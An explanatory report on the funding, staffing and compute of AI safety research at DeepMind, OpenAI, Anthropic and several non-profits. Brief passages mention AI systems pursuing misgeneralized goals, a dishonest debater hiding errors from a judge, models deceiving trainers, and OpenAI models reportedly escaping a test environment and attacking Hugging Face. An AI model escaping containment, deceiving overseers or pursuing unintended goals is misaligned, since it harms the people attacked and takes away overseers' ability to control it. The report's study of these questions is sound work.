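Google funded DeepMind's safety researchers, and investors provided most of the money for OpenAI's. Neither company seems to publish a separate safety budget.

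Salaries are only part of the cost, because experiments on large models also need many specialised chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between developing more capable systems, safety research and serving customers. In the main example, development gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and serving customers 45%. These shares are assumptions, but they help explain why safety teams can find it hard to get more computing power.

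If the company raised the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 20% by taking it all from customers, they would lose a third of theirs. Taking it all from capability research would slow that research by about 16%, because Gan assumes that its speed depends on the square root of its computing power. Safety researchers therefore have to compete for chips with colleagues who bring in revenue or build the next model.

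Safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI could do experiments that outsiders couldn't. In 2021, most people could use GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, only through an interface that returned text. OpenAI's own researchers could look inside the model, retrain it and study unreleased versions.

Managers can also reassign safety staff at any time. A company team may have to argue for its computing power again every few months, whereas a professor with a five-year grant knows roughly how many students it will support.

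Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

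Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published between January 2022 and July 2024. The main subject of 31 was improving human feedback. They found none on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, which is the Center on Long-Term Risk's main subject. The count leaves out unpublished work, and companies may keep some research secret to avoid helping competitors. Still, this mix of topics is roughly what you would expect if companies favoured safety research that also improved their products.

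### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts DeepMind's revenue at about $1bn a year, with similar expenses. Most of the revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for its research. DeepMind's safety team therefore depended on a single funder even more than CHAI did, though that funder was much richer than any AI safety donor.

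DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. DeepMind's founders had taken the risks of advanced AI seriously from the start, but Google still had the final say over the lab's budget.

DeepMind doesn't seem to have published the size of its safety team in 2021. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a guess of 5 to 20 people, out of 1,722 employees, for a slightly later year. Even 20 would have been little more than 1% of the staff.

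By 2022, DeepMind's technical safety researchers were in two main groups, one led by Rohin Shah, who had come from CHAI, and the other by Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI. Allan Dafoe had also joined from GovAI to work on governance.

One of the team's best-known papers, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by Shah and colleagues, is about systems that learn the wrong goal even though their designers rewarded the right behaviour. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it could get a high score by following an expert that always took the correct route. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner even though it lost points by doing so.

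The agent could still move around well, and its reward had been correct throughout. But it had learned to follow its partner instead of learning the order of the spheres, and nothing in training distinguished the two. A more powerful system that made a similar mistake could pursue the wrong goal very competently. The experiment is only a small demonstration and doesn't show how often large systems will make such mistakes.

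Other DeepMind researchers worked on problems in existing products. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues tested several ways to stop a language model from producing offensive text. The methods easily improved the model's score on an automatic toxicity test, but the test often marked harmless text as toxic, and the interventions made the model worse at handling text about minority groups or in their dialects. The results show the risk of optimising a crude measure of good behaviour, though the immediate problem was offensive text rather than a loss of human control.

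In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind's safety team now belonged to a much larger organisation that also built Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

The team seems to have grown after the merger. In 2024 its leaders wrote that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in total. These percentages are the team's own and are hard to interpret without a headcount. The best outside estimate is still the field growth analysis's figure of 30 people for 2025, and it is unclear how much the team has changed since. The leaders also described separate work on alignment and on "frontier safety", which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities.

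### OpenAI becomes a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk as an important donor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised it $30m over three years, more than five times what it had given to launch CHAI. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to come from working closely with OpenAI and influencing its approach to safety, rather than from the research the grant paid for. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were already technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Because of these close ties, Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI well, but its decision to fund OpenAI was less independent.

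In 2019 OpenAI set up a company with capped profits, which the non-profit controlled. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. For example, someone who invested $10m could eventually receive up to $1bn. The cap therefore still allowed enormous profits, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1bn that July. (OpenAI got rid of the cap when it restructured again in 2025.)

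Open Philanthropy's $30m grant was only 3% of Microsoft's investment, so even an offer to renew it would have carried little financial influence. The gap has since become much wider. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI spent $34bn in 2025 on revenue of $13bn (cited in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). At that rate, OpenAI spends the amount of the grant about every eight hours.

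The grant had run out by 2021, when Karnofsky left the board. Helen Toner of CSET joined the same year. In November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days after the staff rebelled, and she lost her seat. A board seat gives a donor lasting influence only if the board can enforce its decisions, which OpenAI's board failed to do in this case.

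### The departures of 2020 and 2021

Most of OpenAI's safety team left from December 2020 onwards. Amodei, who had been vice-president of research, and Chris Olah, who led interpretability work, were among those who went on to start Anthropic. Christiano left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center.

The public explanations for the departures were friendly. OpenAI announced that Amodei and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei later said he had wanted to pursue his own vision of how to build AI safely instead of arguing with someone else's. Christiano said he wanted to do more theoretical work.

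These reasons may well be sincere, but they don't fully explain why so many people needed to leave OpenAI to do safety research. The lack of public criticism is also weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI later made departing staff choose between signing an agreement not to criticise it and losing their shares in the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. It is unclear whether the people who left in 2020 signed anything similar.

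OpenAI lost people who had done some of its best safety research. Olah's group had studied how an image-recognition network detects curves. They described the network's method in English, then used the description to rebuild by hand that part of the network, which has more than 50,000 parameters. The rebuilt version worked roughly as well as the original, which is good evidence that they had understood the method.

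Christiano had worked with Beth Barnes on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They hoped an honest system could always expose the other's mistakes. But they found that a dishonest one could make an argument so complicated that nobody could locate the error, even if the judge knew there was one. They had no solution when they published the problem in December 2020.

OpenAI didn't seem to have replacements ready, but it soon hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment work. That year a team that included Jeffrey Wu trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising those summaries. A person could check each step without reading the whole book, so the method might help people supervise AI systems on tasks too large to check directly.

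OpenAI could rebuild its safety team quickly because it had money and was well known. But OpenAI and DeepMind were partly recruiting from each other, and Jan Leike's move from DeepMind to OpenAI didn't add a researcher to the field.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, which looked like a very large commitment to safety.

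The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. The team would first need a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, for example by having other AI systems help with the evaluation. The team would then have to check that the system was trustworthy. OpenAI proposed to test its checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks detected them. All this would need a lot of computing power, so the promise to provide it was central to the plan.

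The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it could become a much smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fixed amount that started at 20% of the total would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the computing over the four years. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. Team members therefore couldn't work out how large an experiment they could run the following spring.

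A fixed commitment may be a reasonable way to fund safety research. In Gan's simulations, fixing a share before anyone knows how well the research will work does little harm, unless the research also makes AI systems more capable. But the simulated company keeps its commitments, and the main question about OpenAI is whether it kept its own.

### What OpenAI delivered

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. Its computing came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. The team could ask for more between reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused.

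The team did produce one important paper. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues tested whether a weak AI system could supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistaken ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but worse than if it had been trained on correct answers. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had prevented more ambitious work.

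The sources disagreed about when the problems began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after making the promise, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research.

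OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a reply and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but they didn't explain in the reply what happened to the 20%.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" didn't match much traditional AI safety work, but said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

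OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't broken its promise, but it doesn't seem to have published any accounts that would support this. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute, so computing used elsewhere in the company might count. Even 1% or 2% in the first year would fit a plan that left most of the computing until last, though it is hard to believe that OpenAI was saving it for a team it had already disbanded.

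Most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from anonymous sources, some of whom probably had grievances. But they risked losing their jobs or shares by speaking openly, and Leike said much the same under his own name. The team therefore very likely got far less than its members had expected, though the exact amount is uncertain.

Company funding is less secure than the company's wealth suggests. FTX's grantees lost their money because their donor went bankrupt, but OpenAI's team ran short while the company was growing quickly. The team had no enforceable contract, and the managers who had promised it resources could also decide what the promise meant.

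### OpenAI's safety staff since 2024

More people left over the following months. Fortune (2024) names eight researchers who had left by August, including Burns, Wu and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both stayed in the field by joining Anthropic.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a rough estimate of 5 to 20 safety staff at OpenAI. That looks too low for early 2024, because the superalignment team alone had 25 people and others worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. OpenAI doesn't seem to publish a current headcount.

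OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes a single executive in charge of both. The merger could give safety researchers more say over how OpenAI builds its models, but it could also mean that the same person represents both sides when safety and research disagree.

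The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed safeguards. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report, telling Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

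Both accounts describe senior people who each look after a particular risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The name matters less for judging whether the work continues than how many people do it and whether they can delay a release, and OpenAI's statement doesn't address either.

OpenAI has also started to use more computing power for safety, though not necessarily for research. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure's resemblance to the 2023 promise is a coincidence. Monitoring covers what existing models do, while the superalignment team was trying to find out how to control models that didn't exist yet. A company can therefore devote a lot of computing power to monitoring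 and still neglect that research.

### Money and access for outside researchers

The companies also fund researchers elsewhere, but with little money by their own standards. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, announced a $10m fund, mainly for new ways to test models. That December OpenAI offered another $10m in grants for technical safety research, open to academics, students and non-profits. This was a significant addition for outside researchers, since Open Philanthropy gave about $46m for AI safety that year.

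More recent gifts have covered a wider range of subjects. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2m for research on how AI affects children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. That work falls outside AI safety research as this report uses the term.

Access to unreleased models may be worth more to some researchers than another grant. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study its internal systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can use material such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was under a lot of pressure at the time because California had just sued it over the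 Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of a promise Altman made in September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but the agreements limit access to what OpenAI thinks each project needs.

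Apollo's terms give some idea of how independent the work can be. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

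## Anthropic and private investment in safety research

Anthropic raised $124m in 2021, more than three times what the three regular grantmakers gave for AI that year, excluding CSET. Its founders had just left OpenAI and wanted to do safety research on large AI models they would build themselves. Such models need a huge amount of computing power, so most of Anthropic's spending has gone on developing and running them. It is unclear how much has paid for safety research.

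### The first two funding rounds

Dario Amodei started Anthropic with several colleagues and his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. According to Contrary Research, their goal was to build "large-scale AI systems that are steerable, interpretable, and robust". They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

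Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, led Anthropic's $124m round in May 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), which was paying for much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. Several funders of the field's non-profit research therefore also helped to start one of its largest companies.

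Anthropic raised another $580m in April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive. About $500m of that came from FTX, more than 15 times what the FTX Future Fund gave to AI safety that year.

Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time and planned to spend the $580m on infrastructure for studying more powerful models. The money would have paid each employee $300,000 a year for almost 50 years, so salaries can't have been the main expense.

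### How an investment differs from a grant

Grant donors don't expect their money back, so recipients can spend it on research that will never earn revenue. Investors get shares, which are valuable only if people expect the company to make money. Anthropic could spend its first years mostly on research, but it eventually needed a product to sell.

Anthropic released its AI model Claude in March 2023. Two months later it raised $450m in a round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital, with Google among the investors. Amazon promised up to $4bn that September and another $4bn in November 2024. It also supplied computing power and sold access to Claude through its cloud business. By late 2024, the early investors from AI safety had provided only a small part of Anthropic's funding.

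After FTX went bankrupt, many of the Future Fund's grantees had to return donations, but Anthropic kept FTX's $500m investment because FTX had received shares in exchange. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3bn, which helped repay FTX's creditors.

Anthropic's investors have less control than their stakes suggest. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. Google's and Amazon's shares, valued at about $149bn and $159bn in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), have no votes.

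This should make it hard for a shareholder to force Anthropic to cut safety research, but it does much less to reduce the company's need for revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times count of agreements worth up to $807bn for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. Some are conditional, but Anthropic must pay for many of them whether or not it uses the capacity. It therefore has to keep selling products, whoever controls the votes.

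### Why the rounds are not safety spending

Anthropic raised $704m in its first two funding rounds, about 18 times what the three regular grantmakers gave for AI in 2021, excluding CSET. Adding this money to their grants would wrongly make the field look much richer.

Companies can hold the money they raise for years. Anthropic had raised $141.1bn by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93% of the amount raised. Customers' payments had covered a lot of its costs.

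Anthropic spends most of its money on computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the company's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7bn and cited a report that it had spent $4.1bn on training models. The $9.7bn estimate relied on projections from December and was probably too low. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives revenue of nearly $4.6bn for the year and an operating loss of over $8bn, which implies costs of more than $12bn.

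Training costs are hard to classify because the same model can be both a product and a subject of safety research. An accountant could charge the full cost to the product, on the grounds that Anthropic would have built the model anyway. But if safety researchers needed a model that large and nobody else would give them access to one, some of the cost arguably belongs to safety research.

### Who counted as a safety researcher in 2022

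Thomas and Eli guessed that Anthropic had about 35 technical staff in 2022, which fits Anthropic's own figure of about 40 people in total. They estimated that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers and 100 people working on capabilities, but they didn't divide Anthropic's staff between the two. The 35 therefore includes all technical staff, only some of whom would qualify as safety researchers on a narrow definition.

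Chris Olah's interpretability group at Anthropic continued the work he had done at OpenAI on circuits, small parts of a network that do a recognisable job. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The group found that changing one component of the network made more neurons respond to just one thing. Thomas thought models would only get harder to interpret as they grew, but that this group was probably the best placed to find a new approach.

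The people training Claude's predecessors to be "helpful, honest and harmless" are harder to classify. They wanted to make language models behave better, so their work counts as safety research by motive, but a helpful and harmless chatbot is also much easier to sell. Thomas doubted that this work would help align much more capable systems, though he thought it might draw other machine learning researchers' attention to safety.

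Anthropic also studied scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, parameters and computing power. Safety researchers can use these laws to forecast when dangerous capabilities might appear, but companies can also use them to build better models. Thomas guessed that publishing them sped up progress in capabilities, and he would have preferred Anthropic to share the results privately with safety researchers.

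A strict count would probably be well below 35, since it would leave out most of the engineers who built and ran the models. But a count by motive might include nearly all of Anthropic's staff, because the company presented its whole business as a way of making AI safer. Counting by motive works tolerably well for a charity like MIRI, but much less well for a company whose engineers are building a commercial product.

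### The case for building frontier models

Anthropic argues that some safety research needs the most capable models. A weak model can't carry out a complicated plan to deceive its trainers, so researchers can't use it to test whether they would notice one. Some safety methods, such as asking an AI system to criticise its own answers, also need a capable model to work. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a larger one, and it is better to find that out before the larger model is widely used.

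Outsiders had little access to such models in 2021, so a group that wanted to study one closely had to work for a company that owned one or start its own company, which required investors.

Critics reply that a lot of good safety research needs no frontier model. For example, ARC's stolen diamond problem is theoretical, and the Center on Long-Term Risk used tiny games in its bargaining experiments. Labs can also give outside researchers access without anyone founding another competitor, as OpenAI did in its 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR and others, but those agreements came five years too late for anyone choosing in 2021.

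Some critics even doubt that more capable models will help with automated safety research. They argue that only a system clever enough to be dangerous could solve the safety problem. This seems too simple, because an AI system can be useful for running experiments or finding errors long before it could escape human control, though nobody knows how much of the problem such systems can solve.

### The objection that Anthropic speeds up the race

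The more serious objection is that another strong competitor makes it harder for any AI company to slow down. Amodei's career shows how easily safety work can help make AI more capable. At OpenAI he oversaw research on training AI systems from human preferences and played a large part in scaling up the GPT models that led to ChatGPT.

A faster race to build AI leaves everyone working on safety less time. Suppose Anthropic brought dangerous AI systems forward by six months. The field had about 600 technical researchers in 2025, so it would lose about 300 researcher-years of preparation. Anthropic's research would have to be worth more than that to make up for the loss. The loss could be smaller if researchers are much more productive once they have advanced models to study, but they would also have less time to use those models.

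Anthropic usually defends building advanced AI by arguing that other companies would build it anyway, so it is better for a company that cares about safety to be among the leaders. It has given up some business for its principles. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. In April 2026 it limited Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. It also opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US government then moved to restrict its government business.

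Anthropic's AI development has nevertheless sped up. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from using AI to help with the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that they had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

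Amodei had called for the industry to slow down while METR was still doing its assessment. A company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without being hypocritical. But in thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic won't slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI systems to improve themselves. Critics had warned about this race, and fear of losing it is now one of Anthropic's reasons for continuing.

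Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to tell by how much. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the report harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

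METR's finding doesn't show how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, which is the question in dispute. But the claim that others would build the same systems anyway was much stronger in 2021 than it is now, because a company of 40 people could have stopped work and made little difference. If one of the leading companies stopped in 2026, its rivals would feel less pressure and governments would notice.

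### Revenue and staff in 2026

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16bn a year earlier. In September it had about 5,300 staff, more than 130 times as many as in April 2022. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at about $1.5tn. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the public offering and related private sales raised more than $107bn.

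Anthropic doesn't seem to publish how many of its staff work on safety, but the share is probably small. Even if a third of the 600 technical safety researchers counted across the field in 2025 had worked there, they would make up less than 4% of its 2026 workforce. Anthropic may well have hired more safety researchers since, and it may count people as safety staff who are not included in surveys of the field.

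### What Anthropic discloses about safety spending

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20.

Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research computing used by AI-driven research, while Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives it as safety's share of the computing used in AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research, which fits the Globes account better. But Ghaffary describes the work as safety monitoring, which would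 cover much less than safety research as a whole. Only the 6% figure is reasonably reliable, and even that depends on how Anthropic's staff labelled their work in one week.

The S-1 doesn't provide a better breakdown. Gan quotes Anthropic as planning its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company treats its chips as one pool that it can move between research, customers and internal use, so it doesn't keep the accounts an auditor would need to check its safety spending. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main part of the prospectus deal with risks, including AI systems that might resist being shut down, but investors can learn rather little from it about what Anthropic spends on preventing such dangers.

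The filing supports a rough estimate that Anthropic spent between about $270m and $390m on computing for safety in the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95bn in those six months. At most 27% of spending on computing served paying customers, and the rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users. The estimate assumes that research took between half and 73% of the $8.95bn, and that safety got 6% of the research share.

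At that rate, Anthropic would spend $540m to $780m a year on computing for safety, not counting researchers' pay. Known funders gave about $566m to AI safety in 2025, so Anthropic may be spending about as much as all of them combined, even though safety gets only a small share of its research computing. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the week in July may have been unusual and Anthropic decides what counts as safety.

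Counting publications is another way to estimate safety's share of a company's research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety, capabilities and other work, then estimated how safety's share changed over time. But its data for DeepMind came from an index of papers, while its data for OpenAI and Anthropic came from posts on their websites. A company has reasons to publicise its safety research and keep its best training methods secret, so its website will probably make safety look like a larger part of its work than it is.

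### Giving by founders, staff and early investors

Anthropic's success could eventually bring much more money to independent safety research than its early investors gave. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated the seven founders' fortunes at roughly $20bn each at the November offer price, or about $140bn in total. At that valuation, the pledge would be worth about $112bn. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be about twice what known funders gave to it in 2025.

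Most of this wealth is still in Anthropic shares, whose price could fall a long way before the founders sell them. They sold more than 23 million shares for about $2bn in the public offering, but it is unclear how much of that they will give away, or when.

Amodei also wrote that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic would match their donations. Employees hold special shares that give them votes on certain matters, and thezvi reports that these votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

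Some of Anthropic's early investors gave to AI safety before the company existed, so it is hard to tell how much of their later giving is due to its success. Tallinn's donations aren't broken down by the source of his wealth. If Macroscopic is a later name for CERR, as seems likely, its Anthropic shares may be helping to fund the $100m it plans to give in 2026.

There doesn't seem to be a public total for how much the founders and employees have given to safety research. Their pledges cover charity in general, and someone who works on AI may prefer to donate to global health. Donations that do reach the field will create a conflict of interest, because researchers who depend on them may have to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe, and a negative assessment could reduce the value of their donors' shares.

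## The organisations compared by money, staff and research topics

MIRI spent about $7.5m in 2021, more than the five other AI safety groups with published figures combined. It looks much less dominant if you count staff instead of money, or include estimates for FHI, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the companies.

The comparison includes three small groups. Ought, in San Francisco, studied how to break hard questions into pieces that people can check one at a time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) wrote mainly about AI ethics and governance. AI Impacts, a project of MIRI with its own funding, researched how and when advanced AI might arrive.

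| Organisation | Host | Main payer | Spending, 2021 | Staff | Runway, end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Independent | Cryptocurrency donors | $7.5m | 11 researchers | 5 years |
| CLR | Independent | Center for Emerging Risk Research | $1.83m (planned) | 5–10 | – |
| Ought | Independent | – | $1.4m | 10 | 1.9 years |
| CSER | Cambridge | Research grants and private gifts | $1.3m | – | Grants end by mid-2024 |
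| CHAI | UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $1.25m | About 20 | 6 years |
| GCRI | Independent | – | $0.415m | – | 1.7 years |
| AI Impacts | MIRI | – | $0.24m | 1–2 | 0.5 years |
| FHI | Oxford | Open Philanthropy | – | About 20 | – |
| GovAI | Oxford, then independent | – | – | – | 2–3 years |
| Redwood Research | Independent | – | – | 12–15 researchers | – |
| ARC | Independent | – | – | 3 researchers | – |
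| DeepMind | Google | Google | – | 20–25 | – |
| OpenAI | Company | Investors | – | 30 | – |
| Anthropic | Company | Investors | – | About 35 technical staff | – |

The staff figures are Thomas and Eli's estimates from summer 2022, except for AI Impacts, whose figure is for 2021. A dash means the figure is unclear or, for a company's runway, doesn't apply. Most of the non-profits without a spending figure had little reason to publish a budget, because they had enough money or, in FHI's case, weren't allowed to ask for it.

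AI Impacts had the shortest runway, partly because it planned to spend $650,000 in 2022, nearly three times as much as in 2021. At its 2021 rate of spending, the same money would have lasted about 17 months, still a little less than GCRI's runway.

### Money and people

MIRI spent about $680,000 for each of its 11 researchers, compared with $140,000 a person at Ought and just over $60,000 at CHAI. These figures don't measure pay, because MIRI's budget also covered its other staff and its offices, while Berkeley and outside fellowships paid for many of the people at CHAI.

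MIRI's headcount was typical of the field. Thomas and Eli's estimates for CHAI, FHI, Redwood, MIRI, Ought, CLR and ARC add up to about 85 people, of whom 13% were at MIRI. The total includes a generous count for FHI, where Thomas and Eli could identify only about three people doing technical AI safety research.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had almost exactly as many people as those seven groups. But the figure for Anthropic includes all its technical staff, so the number of safety researchers at the three companies was probably somewhat lower.

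Other headcounts from the time are hard to use as a check because they often share a source. A reader commenting on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) pointed out that two popular introductions to the subject both gave a figure of about 300 people and relied on AI Watch, an online list. That list had 778 names in 2020, but many of those people were inactive or worked on other risks, and its last big update had been in 2018.

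### How concentrated the spending was

One way to measure concentration is to square each organisation's share of total spending and add up the squares. The result is 1 if one organisation does all the spending, and close to 0 if many organisations spend equal amounts. Economists use the same measure to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

Six of the groups in the table disclosed what they spent in 2021, a total of $12.1m. MIRI had 62% of this, Ought 12%, CSER 11%, CHAI 10%, GCRI 3% and AI Impacts 2%, which gives:

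0.62² + 0.12² + 0.11² + 0.10² + 0.03² + 0.02² ≈ 0.42

Two or three organisations of equal size would give about the same sum. MIRI accounts for nearly all of the sum. Without MIRI, the sum for the other five would be 0.26, about the same as for four organisations of equal size.

The calculation includes all of CSER's and GCRI's spending, though both also study disasters unrelated to AI. If only a quarter of CSER's budget went to AI, MIRI's share would rise to 67% and the sum of the squared shares to 0.49.

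Adding the missing organisations makes spending look less concentrated. CLR planned to spend $1.83m, and including it lowers MIRI's share to 54%. FHI's spending is a guess, but 20 people at the $134,000 per person that CLR had budgeted would cost about $2.7m. Including that as well lowers MIRI's share to 45% and the sum of squared shares to 0.26. If FHI spent $5m instead, the sum would only fall to 0.25.

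### What the companies' safety teams cost

The companies are harder to include. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated what their safety teams would cost to run as non-profits by multiplying the size of each team by its median salary, then doubling the result. The doubling covers payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions, which typically add about 30% to the cost of a salary, as well as expenses such as offices, travel and computing.

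McAleese assumed that OpenAI had 5 to 20 safety researchers at about $600,000 each, which gave a range of $2.9m to $20m a year. The ranges were $1.6m to $15m for DeepMind, $6.2m to $32m for Anthropic, and $1.2m to $5.5m for the start-up Conjecture. The combined estimate was $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m.

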